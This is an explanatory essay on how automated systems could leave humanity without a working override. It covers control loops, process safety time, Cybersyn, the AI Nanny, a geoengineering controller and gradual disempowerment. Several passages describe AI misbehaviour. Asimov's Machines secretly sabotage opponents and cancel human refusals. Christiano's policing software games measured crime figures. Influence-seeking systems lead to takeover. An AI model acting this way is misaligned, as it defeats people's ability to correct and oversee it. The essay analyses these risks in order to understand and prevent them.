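# A world run by algorithms with no human override: how it could arise, how close it is, and what would prevent it

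## What would it mean for the world to run with no human override?

The autopilot scenario is a possible future in which automated systems run the world's economy, infrastructure and government, and no person or institution can stop or redirect them. The systems need not be hostile or even especially clever. The scenario's defining feature is the lack of an override, which is a person's practical ability to halt an automated system or replace its decision.

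The autopilot scenario has no canonical source, and people use the label to mean different things. The closest to an official definition is that of a related term, "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes this definition from the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have not agreed on that term's meaning either. The autopilot scenario covers more kinds of machine, because much of the automation that could run the world is not general-purpose AI, and a good deal of it works on the same principle as a thermostat.

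### Control loops

A thermostat repeatedly measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the target on the dial, and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. This cycle is a control loop, and the part that determines what to do (a metal strip in an old thermostat, a few lines of code in a new one) is the controller. The person in the house can control the loop in two separate ways, by turning the dial to change its target or by cutting the power to stop it. Neither requires understanding how the thermostat works.

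An aircraft autopilot is a set of such loops. Many times a second, it measures the aircraft's heading, altitude and tilt, compares them with what the pilots have set, and moves the control surfaces. Because a mistake can kill everyone on board, regulators specify the override in detail. The US rule for airliners, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a quick disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel, within easy reach of someone who is flying. The helicopter rule, *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, also requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

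The autopilot disconnect button is the visible part of this arrangement and probably the easiest to supply. It is useful because a pilot is sitting next to it and the aircraft can be flown by hand.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the process has to wait for their approval. The step where it waits is a veto point. A person is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while they watch and can intervene. A person is *out of the loop* when the process acts and nobody can intervene, or when they find out too late for it to matter.

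Weapons show why designers move people from one position to the next. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive on weapon autonomy allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets, though never people, when defending crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". If thirty missiles arrive together, an officer cannot approve thirty interceptions one by one, so the officer supervises. Under the US definition, an autonomous weapon need only be able to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. If it has no supervisor either, the person is out of the loop. As War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet, points out, US policy does not forbid this, though many officials and commentators believe it does. For some autonomous weapons, the policy adds two rounds of senior review to the usual checks.

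Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a finer scale with ten levels. They were studying remote-controlled manipulators for deep-sea work and wanted to describe how much of a job an operator might hand to a computer. In condensed form, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
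| 2 | The computer helps by listing the options |
| 3 | The computer lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
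| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Up to level 5 the person is in the loop, and at level 6 the person is on the loop. From level 7 the person learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all. The scale describes how designers have divided the work, so it is only a rough guide to how much control the person has. At level 7 a person may still have a good override if the action is easy to undo, while at level 5 a person who approves everything unread has very little control.

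### Four conditions of a working override

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write that a human reviewer needs adequate evidence, enough time to judge it, the right to intervene, and a way to change the result. Without these, approval becomes a formality. They also note that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet still find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative to the service.

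Human override depends on four conditions. Someone must have the *authority* to stop the system, a technical *means* of stopping it, and enough *time* to use it. The consequences of stopping must also be bearable, which in practice requires a *fallback*, another way to provide the service while the system is off.

Time is the one condition that fits in a formula:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to irreversible harm

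Chemical engineers have long worked with a version of this, and they call the right-hand side the process safety time. The industry body EEMUA defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

The British guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a petrol tank with an alarm that sounds 40 minutes before the tank would overflow. The operators need 30 minutes, at worst, to complete their response, which leaves ten minutes to spare. Suppose they take 5 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to decide what to do and 20 to stop the flow (the guidance gives only the total). If the depot doubled the pumping rate, the tank would overflow 20 minutes after the alarm, but the response would still take 30, so petrol would spill for ten minutes before the operators stopped the flow. They would have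 lost the override, even though they had the same authority and the same valve as before.

Even when the inequality is met, the response can still fail. The guidance cites one estimate that operators fail to act on an alarm one time in ten when they have 10 minutes, and one time in a hundred when they have 40. For the example tank, it adds the chance that the alarm equipment fails and gets a failure probability of 0.017, or about one failure in 59 demands. It also warns against counting two alarms as two safeguards when both depend on the same control room, because a single distraction could cause operators to miss both.

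Many industrial processes leave operators much less time to respond than a petrol tank does. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) modelled part of a plant that makes para-xylene, an industrial chemical. They estimated the available time by dividing the gap between the alarm reading and the dangerous reading by the rate of change. In the distillation column, the alarm was set at 0.9 bar and the design limit was 5.3 bar, a gap of 4.4 bar. The guideline they used recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes. To leave even 20 minutes, the pressure could rise by no more than 0.22 bar a minute. In the simulation it rose faster, and the two other faults they modelled also left far less time than the minimum. Their formula also favours the operator, because it counts time only from the alarm, and a fault may have been developing for some time before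 then.

*Process Safety Time (PST)*, a Chevron Thailand presentation (Soponpalarom, 2026), gives results for two gas vessels at the far end of the range. A simple calculation puts the available time at 5.5 and 4.6 seconds, and a fuller simulation puts it at 15.3 and 6.0 seconds. The presentation also reports several cases in which the safeguards were slower than the hazard. Such mismatches can go unnoticed as a plant gradually departs from its original design assumptions.

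Nobody can reliably detect a problem, decide what to do and act within six seconds, so engineers use a circuit breaker, a preset rule that automatically halts the process when a reading crosses a limit. People still exercise control by choosing the limit in advance and deciding afterwards whether to restart. This can be a reasonable form of control, provided the halted process stays safe long enough for someone to decide what to do next.

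### How an override can exist in law and be absent in fact

Human override is lost if any one of the four conditions is missing. At the petrol depot, the night operator may need the consent of a manager who is not answering the phone (no authority), or the valve may have seized (no means). Or the tank may be the only source of fuel for a city's power station in January, so that stopping the flow would black out the city, even though it would be legal, easy and quick.

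People can also lose the time to intervene when a system runs no faster than usual. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, as Akintoye and Harrow recount, a level sensor failed and the operator, who had the authority to stop the incoming fuel, received no high-level alarm. An independent switch that should have cut off the fuel also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. Even if a government confirmed that every automated system in the country had a working stop button, it could still have no override over some of them, because operators might not learn in time that they needed to press it.

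The fallback is the most debatable of the four, because someone who can stop a system only by causing terrible harm can, strictly speaking, still stop it. Gruetzemacher's most extreme response plans rely on this. They include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage, when the alternative is an existential disaster. But Gruetzemacher adopts a definition of loss of control that includes situations where recovery is possible but "extremely costly". *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an older warning that people could come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

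The stricter standard seems right for this subject. People might use a ruinous override against an attack, but nobody would use one to correct a bad pension rule or a wasteful allocation of water, and directing a society consists mostly of corrections of about that size. An override can be more or less bearable to use, so this condition is a matter of degree. The worse the fallback, the larger the error people will tolerate before they use the override.

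### Three things the scenario is not

A *hostile AI takeover* is one way of losing control. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss, in which an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental loss, which has structural causes, such as people becoming too dependent on the systems or many systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise. If people survived a successful takeover, they might well have no override. But the autopilot scenario describes the lack of an override, whatever its cause, and could come about without any machine resisting people. The remedy depends on the cause, because an adversary adapts to whatever people do to contain it, whereas an accidental spiral should end, on Gruetzemacher's account, once someone breaks the links between the systems.

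*Human dictators with obedient machines* are a different problem, because the override works but only a handful of people control it. Their subjects might find daily life hard to distinguish from the autopilot scenario, since in both cases decisions come from a system they cannot stop. But a dictator can change course, negotiate a deal or be succeeded by someone else, and the machines will follow. The boundary between the two scenarios is not sharp. A ruler who approves whatever the system recommends, because nobody in the government can judge the recommendations any more, has probably entered the autopilot scenario without noticing.

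*Ordinary heavy automation* may involve just as many machines. An airliner can spend most of a flight on autopilot and satisfy all four conditions throughout. The pilots have the authority to take over, a button that disconnects the autopilot, usually enough altitude to give them time, and the ability to fly the plane themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that delegation alone does not disempower people, so long as they keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The share of the economy that is automated is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how close the scenario is.

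### Two forms

The scenario comes in two forms. In the unplanned form, many separate organisations automate for their own reasons, and their systems come to depend on one another. This slow loss of human influence is best known as "gradual disempowerment", from the title of a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) suggests that it may be more plausible than the sudden rise of a single misaligned system, and that people might not notice it until society depends almost completely on AI. This is a judgement, as nobody has the data to measure the probability.

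In the unplanned form, every local override could still work. A port can stop its cranes and a bank can suspend its trading software. But as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, stopping one component does not necessarily stop the process it belongs to. Perhaps no institution has the authority to stop all the components together, or has a list of them.

In the planned form, somebody builds one controller to run the world's main systems, or puts an existing one in charge of them. All four conditions are design choices, at least at the start. The builders decide who may stop the controller and how, how long it must wait before an irreversible step, and what people would live on while it was off.

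## What would a global controller built on purpose look like?

Novelists, engineers and philosophers have been designing controllers for whole societies for more than a century. Governments have seriously considered building only two of them, each for a single country. The only planetary controller that anyone has specified down to its coefficients has run only in climate models.

### Two stories

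In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and the Machine supplies air, food, light and conversation at the press of a button. The Central Committee only announces changes that it did not cause. Many people have mastered part of the Machine's instructions, but nobody alive understands the whole of it. A Mending Apparatus repairs faults until it breaks down too. Then the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die because they can't repair it or live without it.

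Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes a subtler loss of control. Four giant computers, called the Machines, calculate what each region of the world should produce. Executives may ignore the advice, and some do. When small errors appear, such as too much steel or a canal behind schedule, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making them deliberately. The Machines allow for some disobedience by adjusting their next instructions to cancel it. They also arrange minor setbacks that reduce their opponents' influence, having calculated that humanity would be worse off without the Machines.

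Asimov's executives are like someone who opens a window to cool a room while the thermostat is still set to 20 degrees. The heating runs longer and the room stays at 20. Control engineers call the open window a disturbance, and a good control loop cancels disturbances. A human decision is therefore an override only if it changes the target or stops the loop. If the controller compensates for it like any other disturbance, refusing does not change the outcome, however often people do it.

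### Two national economies

In October 1961, in time for a Communist Party congress, Soviet scientists published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, as Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Soviet enthusiasts hoped to apply cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to the planned economy. The most ambitious scheme was OGAS, a national automated system for collecting and processing economic information, which the mathematician Viktor Glushkov promoted from 1962. He wanted telephone lines to connect one computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other cities and up to 20,000 terminals in workplaces. The network would have measured production and supply, helped to calculate the plan, and acted through the state's existing system of orders to factories. Glushkov also hoped that electronic payments would eventually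 replace money. Officials would have kept the formal power to change the plan.

The leadership refused the funding in 1970, and the party congress of 1971 endorsed only an expansion of local information systems. The obstacles were largely political. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) follows the network proposals through the many party and government agencies that debated and revised them. According to MIT Press Bookstore's summary of his book, the historian Benjamin Peters blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and bureaucrats. Such obstacles would also make it difficult to create a global controller by agreement. A ministry that supplies its figures to a central system gives up some of its influence, and OGAS needed the consent of many ministries within just one state.

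Chile got further. By 1971 Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was nationalising firms faster than it could learn to manage them, and an official named Fernando Flores asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. Their Project Cybersyn had four parts: a telex network for sending typed messages, statistical software, an economic simulator and an operations room. Beer could use only one mainframe computer. The network started with 400 telex machines that a previous government had bought but never installed, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*.

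Engineers first visited a factory and drew a flowchart of its production. With the workers' help, they found the bottlenecks, chose a few figures to watch, such as output, raw materials and absences, and set an acceptable range for each. The factory then telexed its figures to Santiago every day. The software estimated whether an unusual number was a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.

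Suppose absences at a textile mill rose above the acceptable range. The mill would receive an alert and have a set time to solve the problem. If it failed, the alert would pass up to the managers of that branch of industry, then to the sector, and finally to the national level, where officials would discuss it in the operations room. Beer called these signals "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

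Cybersyn sent the alert up automatically, but people chose the remedy at every level, so humans kept the ability to override the system. The time limit did restrict the factory's independence, because its managers could work on a problem alone only for as long as the designers allowed.

Much of this remained a design. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) reports that by January 1973 the team had working prototypes of everything except the simulator. By one count, the system included about a quarter of the nationalised industries to some degree; by another, engineers had modelled and connected about twenty factories. Only the telex network was in regular use. When forty thousand truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the network carried an estimated 2,000 messages a day, which helped officials find trucks, fuel and open roads. The strike also convinced Flores that the system could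 do little about inflation, falling copper prices or the lack of foreign credit.

A British newspaper ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer", which Medina calls untrue. The critic John Adams called Beer's underlying model of organisation "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". Werner Ulrich objected more precisely in 1981 that Cybersyn could help workers to meet production goals but not to choose them. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, replies that such critics leave "freedom" too vague, and that Chile's leaders were not hostile to democracy.

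Thomas's defence of the leaders is a weak answer to Ulrich, since a tool can outlast the government that commissioned it, as Cybersyn nearly did. The military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and officers questioned the team about the system before losing interest. The new regime later privatised most of the firms that Cybersyn was meant to coordinate and had no use for a system to run them.

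### Proposals for the whole world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for a world with a single centre of control in "What Is a Singleton?" (2006). A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making body at the highest level can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a dominant AI would all qualify. The definition does not specify what a singleton measures, how it acts, or whether people could redirect it. Voters could redirect a world democracy, so a singleton need not be an autopilot scenario. Whether a singleton would be permanent or desirable is a separate dispute.

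The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny" in a 2012 paper, "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?" (The singularity is a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence.) The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people. It would monitor the world through a global surveillance network and act through a large force of robots and automated buildings, factories and vehicles. Its fixed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threatened its other goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.

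Goertzel also lists some protections for people. The Nanny should avoid any action whose result a strong majority would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and should be open to thoughtful suggestions that it has misinterpreted its goals. These protections are weaker than a veto point because nobody votes, and the Nanny itself predicts what the majority would think. The Nanny must give up control within 200 years, but to a more intelligent AI rather than to humans.

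Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) considers what might be necessary if some future invention allowed a small group to destroy civilisation. One answer is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone would wear a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones, and software would interpret the recordings in real time. If the software flagged something suspicious, a human officer would review the feed and could question the wearer, or send a drone or the police. Bostrom offers this as a thought experiment and does not recommend building it today.

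The panopticon requires a person to review each case before any arrest, and the staffing looks feasible. If the software flagged one person in a thousand each day, officers would have about eight million feeds to review. At ten minutes each, one officer could review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the world would need around 170,000 officers on duty each day. But the officers would see only what the software had flagged, and the wearers could not opt out. The design includes a human veto over individual interventions but is much less specific about who could shut down the whole system.

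More recent advocates start from ecology. Sherman, in *Planetary Platform Automation*, builds on Buckminster Fuller's 1969 image of Earth as a spaceship and asks people to think of intelligent planetary operations as "operations without operators". The main example is a planetary mechanism that automatically sets prices based on carbon output, so that nobody has to persuade individuals or governments to change their behaviour. People would design such systems rather than operate them. The example doesn't specify who would set the formula or who could suspend it if, say, a price spike made food unaffordable. If nobody could, the mechanism would have removed the political bargaining that normally corrects such mistakes.

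Halpern (2026), in *A Government of Agents*, sees the beginnings of this approach in existing platforms and is much more critical of it. The European Union is building a digital model of the Earth called Destination Earth, the chipmaker Nvidia sells AI weather prediction, and the software company Palantir markets automation for "every decision". Halpern objects that democratic legitimacy depends on deliberating before acting, whereas a system that learns by constant experiment acts first and assesses the result later. The objection applies less to a weather forecast, which does not close a control loop unless someone connects it to a machine or an institution that acts on it.

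### A planetary thermostat in simulation

Climate scientists have specified such a controller in full. It would offset global warming by putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it forms a haze that reflects some sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2017) used a controller to set the injections in a detailed climate model, over the simulated years 2020 to 2099, under a scenario of high greenhouse gas emissions.

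The controller was designed to keep three measures at their 2020 levels: the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. Once a year, it recalculated how much to inject at each of four latitudes (30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N).

Each calculation started with a forecast. In the model, the globe would warm by 0.0595 °C a year without injections. The researchers measured haze by its optical depth, which expresses how strongly it blocks light, and estimated that one unit would cool the globe by 5.26 °C. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 0.011 units of extra haze needed each year. The controller then corrected the forecast using the temperatures it had observed:

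haze needed = 0.011 × years since 2020 + 0.028 × latest error + 0.028 × sum of all yearly errors

The error is the number of degrees by which a year was too warm. The controller uses the latest error to respond to current conditions, and the sum of the errors to correct small ones that persist. The sum keeps growing, and the correction grows with it, until the temperature returns to the target. Similar formulas handle the other two targets and allow for the effect that correcting one has on the others. A last set of formulas converts the required pattern of haze into tonnes of sulphur dioxide at each latitude.

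Suppose that ten years after the start, the latest year was 0.2 °C too warm, the yearly errors add up to 0.5 °C, and the other two targets have been met exactly throughout. The haze needed according to the forecast is 0.11 units. The correction adds 0.028 × 0.2 + 0.028 × 0.5, or about 0.02, for a total of about 0.13. The remaining formulas then give the following injections for the year.

| Latitude | Forecast alone (million tonnes) | With correction (million tonnes) |
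|---|---|---|
| 30°S | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 15°S | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 15°N | 0 | 0.3 |
| 30°N | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Total | 8.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the increase is at 15°S. Extra haze tends to cool the north more than the south, so the controller shifts the injections south to compensate.

Over 80 years the loop kept the global temperature close to its target, with a typical departure of 0.19 °C, in a model that would otherwise have warmed by nearly 5 °C. Part of the researchers' forecast was wrong, but the feedback corrected for it without anyone having to diagnose the mistake. However, the loop required enormous amounts of sulphur dioxide, reaching 51 million tonnes in the last year. By then the average haze was more than twice as thick as the peak after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

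The controller also left problems that its targets did not cover. Because the targets were annual averages, summers came out too cool and winters too warm. Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level, which could matter more to a farmer than any of the three temperatures. Kravitz and colleagues say they are not qualified to choose the objectives. They had not yet tested this controller in a second climate model, although earlier versions that dimmed the sun had worked in two models.

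*Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) compares a feedback controller that injects aerosols at several latitudes with four simpler strategies. Its simulations begin in 2035 and lower the temperature target from about 1.5 °C to 1.0 °C above pre-industrial levels over ten years. People cannot correct a side effect until they can distinguish it from natural variation, so how soon it becomes detectable matters for human control. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) suggests that a real system should start with a gradual increase for testing, during which operators could trace an observed particle back to the time and place of its release. The proposal would also limit heating of the lower stratosphere over the tropics to 1.5 °C.

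In theory, human control of such a system looks easy because the controller acts once a year. A government would have months to review the next set of injections, and it could change the targets or ground the aircraft. The table compares this design with the others.

| Design | Measures | Acts through | Human override | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster's Machine | Faults and requests | All life support | None that works | Fiction |
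| Asimov's Machines | The world economy | Advice to executives | Formal, but cancelled out | Fiction |
| OGAS | Production and supply | State planning orders | Officials can change the plan | Planned, never funded as a national system |
| Cybersyn | Daily factory figures | Alerts to managers | Yes, at every level | Partly built, 1971–73 |
| AI Nanny | Global surveillance | Robots and automated infrastructure | Only through the AI's own goals | Imagined |
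| Panopticon | Everyone's actions | Officers, drones and police | Officers review each alert | Imagined |
| Automatic carbon price | Carbon output | Prices | Unspecified | Imagined |
| Climate controller | Three temperatures | Sulphur injections | Easy to stop, harmful if sudden | Simulated |

### When switching off does the harm

Sulphur haze masks warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. The haze falls out of the stratosphere within a few years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the injections stopped suddenly, temperatures would quickly climb back towards the level they would have reached without them, a rebound called termination shock (Parker and Irvine, 2018).

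Much of the danger comes from the speed of the warming, because people, crops and wildlife would have less time to adapt. SRM360's *What is termination shock* cites a study in which species would have to migrate almost three times faster, on average, than under moderate warming to stay in a suitable habitat. Rapid changes in temperature and rainfall could also reduce food production in many regions.

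Parker and Irvine nevertheless think that people have exaggerated the risk. One of their reasons, reported in climatechange.ie's *Solar geoengineering*, is that the existing haze would last long enough to leave a few months to restart the injections before temperatures rose appreciably. SRM360's *Termination shock*, drawing on simulations from 2024, also indicates that restarting within a few months could avoid the rapid warming. The argument is persuasive for accidents, such as a storm that destroys an airfield. It is less helpful if people stopped the injections because they had discovered a serious side effect, which restarting would bring back.

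Their safest course would be to phase out the injections slowly, perhaps over decades, and accept the side effect in the meantime. Precautions against an accidental stop could also make a deliberate one harder. With spare aircraft and several countries ready to take over, the injections would continue even if any one operator dropped out, so no single government could end them.

The override also becomes more dangerous to use over time, even if nobody touches the controls. Ten years into the simulation by Kravitz and colleagues, the haze was offsetting about 0.6 °C of warming, and a sudden stop would have been unpleasant. A stop in 2099 would have been much worse, because the haze was by then offsetting about 4.7 °C.

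## How could human control be lost without anyone deciding to give it up?

Somebody would have to decide to build a planetary thermostat or an AI Nanny. The unplanned form of the autopilot scenario needs only a great many smaller decisions, each of which looks sensible to the person making it. The argument that these could add up to a world without an override has five premises:

1. Automated systems often act faster than people can understand and correct them.
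2. Competition rewards organisations that remove human review.
3. Markets, culture and governments have served people largely because they needed people, and AI reduces that need.
4. People who lose influence over one of these find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
5. Dependence on automation grows until people can no longer reverse it.

Engineers have documented the problem of speed thoroughly. There is some direct evidence that competition puts pressure on human review. The idea that institutions treat people better when they need them has some historical support. The claims that the losses would spread and become irreversible are mostly conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the others.

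### Machines faster than their supervisors

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was already worried about the speed of computers when they could play chess only at an amateur level. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but they might do so long after it had finished, when their criticism was no longer useful. In that case, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified".

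Wiener compared the human supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their legs. Similarly, the operator at Buncefield could have stopped the fuel but received no alarm. Wiener also imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Even a factory that takes months to fill the warehouse could bankrupt him if information about sales reaches him too late.

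One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program at IBM that could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have come from the programmer or follow from the programmer's rules. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but a poor one to the problem of the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to do.

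Two decades later, in draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He conceded, however, that computers no longer had the limits that had reassured Wiener in 1952.

Gas vessels that can become dangerous within seconds support Wiener's argument, but people still control them through circuit breakers. The question is then whether organisations will keep paying people to do the slower work of setting and revising the limits.

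### The price of a human review

Rahul Chandel, a software engineer, describes the pressure from his own experience in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. His team ran a messaging platform that sent two million confirmations and compliance alerts a second across 47 markets. Each new algorithm needed weeks of legal and compliance review, and European requirements once halted the entire operation for several weeks. Chandel calls this governance "our choke point". He proposes that software interpret and enforce the rules itself, without waiting for people.

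A reader objected that such a system would be governing itself, as if companies wrote and enforced their own laws. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules and that high-stakes cases should stop and go to a person. This is only one engineer's account, but it shows both the pressure to skip human review and what holds that pressure back, since the company waited for the review even though it was expensive.

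A simple game shows how competition could change that. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same service, and each can keep or drop human review of its AI's decisions. The table gives their yearly profits in millions, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its review, A earns 3 million by keeping its own and 4 million by dropping it, because A becomes faster and cheaper and takes some of B's customers. If B drops its review, A earns 1 million by keeping its own and 2 million by dropping it. A therefore earns one million more by dropping its review, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both firms drop their reviews and earn 2 million each instead of 3 million, because neither gains customers from the other and both make more errors.

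A rule that binds both firms changes the result. If a firm that drops the review is always fined 2, it earns 2 or 0 instead of 4 or 2, while a firm that keeps the review still earns 3 or 1. Both firms then keep it and are better off than without the rule, so they might lobby for one. For the rule to work, the expected fine has to exceed 1, so if inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine must be more than 4.

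If a rule binds only A, A earns 1 and B earns 4. A country that requires human review when its trading partners don't is in A's position. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

The firms might also keep human review without a rule if they compete year after year. Suppose each firm keeps its review as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other drops it. The firm that drops its review first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. It therefore loses overall if it values a profit next year at more than half the same profit this year, as most firms presumably do. But each firm has to be able to tell whether the other is really reviewing, and from outside, careful review looks much like automatic approval. Such agreements also become harder to maintain as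 the number of firms grows.

All of this depends on the 4 in the table. If a firm that dropped its review could expect to lose more than 1 through lawsuits and departing customers, it would keep the review, and competition would do no harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similarly optimistic view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), arguing that society will adopt AI slowly and that people can retain control of it.

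Their objection is probably strongest in industries like aviation, where a failure is obvious and ruinous for the company responsible. It is weaker in lending or advertising, where errors harm other people, who may never trace them to an algorithm. Slow adoption would help by giving governments more time to write rules and observe the effects. But it would not reverse the incentives, and gradual disempowerment does not depend on fast adoption.

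### Companies that need no people

In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an extreme case of people being replaced. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys a car to drive a child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots because this is more profitable, and an automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the business no longer has anything to do with what anyone wants.

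In Alexander's simplest version, one company uses steel to make mining robots and another uses those robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted either product.

Alexander doubted this himself. The first companies must sell to people, and later companies to earlier ones, so every chain of demand should lead back to a human customer. He thought a closed loop could form only by accident, or if each of a hundred layers of suppliers served the next one slightly wrongly and the errors added up. He also expected superintelligence to arrive before such an economy had time to develop.

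Murphy (2016), in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, added that robots could not multiply without permission if people owned the iron mines. A commenter answered that efficient robots could buy the mines from their owners, legally and at a fair price. Murphy is right that owners cannot lose control of an economy without selling something, but each sale might look like a good deal. Ownership may also protect people less than Murphy assumes. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

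Alexander's companies make things that nobody wants, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano was more concerned about systems that deliver something close to what people want. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure". Suppose a city judges its policing software by the number of reported crimes. The software could reduce that number by preventing crime, or by making crimes tedious to report. If the second method is easier, training will tend to find it, and the official figures will still improve. The bottle factory's owner received sales reports late, but the city's reports would also be misleading.

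The second part of Christiano's essay describes something closer to a takeover. Training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely risk involves a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, proposed a more plausible mechanism for the automated economy, which he called the "production web". *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a 2023 description by Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate internally to work faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals also close faster. For example, a factory's purchasing software might have to order a replacement part within the hour. If one supplier's software quotes a price in a second and another's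 sales manager replies after lunch, the second supplier loses the order even if its parts are cheaper and better.

Unlike in the two-firm game, the firm that keeps its people loses its business partners as well as its customers. Critch and Russell argue that once enough automated companies supply one another with everything they need, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being. Critch has estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is a personal judgement, and no one has observed a production web. Software already trades with other software at high speed, but no group of companies can mine, build, repair and power everything it uses without people.

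### Why markets and governments have served people

Kulveit and colleagues make this argument most fully. They call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. In their account, people keep it aligned both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and without trying, because the system cannot run without their work and thought. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

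A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money to spend because somebody wants the customer's work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and by the paper's figures workers had received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, wages will no longer be people's main source of money, and producers will have less reason to make what people want.

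Employers have several reasons besides savings to make this change. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers, whereas a new employee needs years of education. Employers must follow wage and safety laws for people but face few comparable rules for software. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

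The warning signs might be misleading. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or a state income while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the worse one, automated companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

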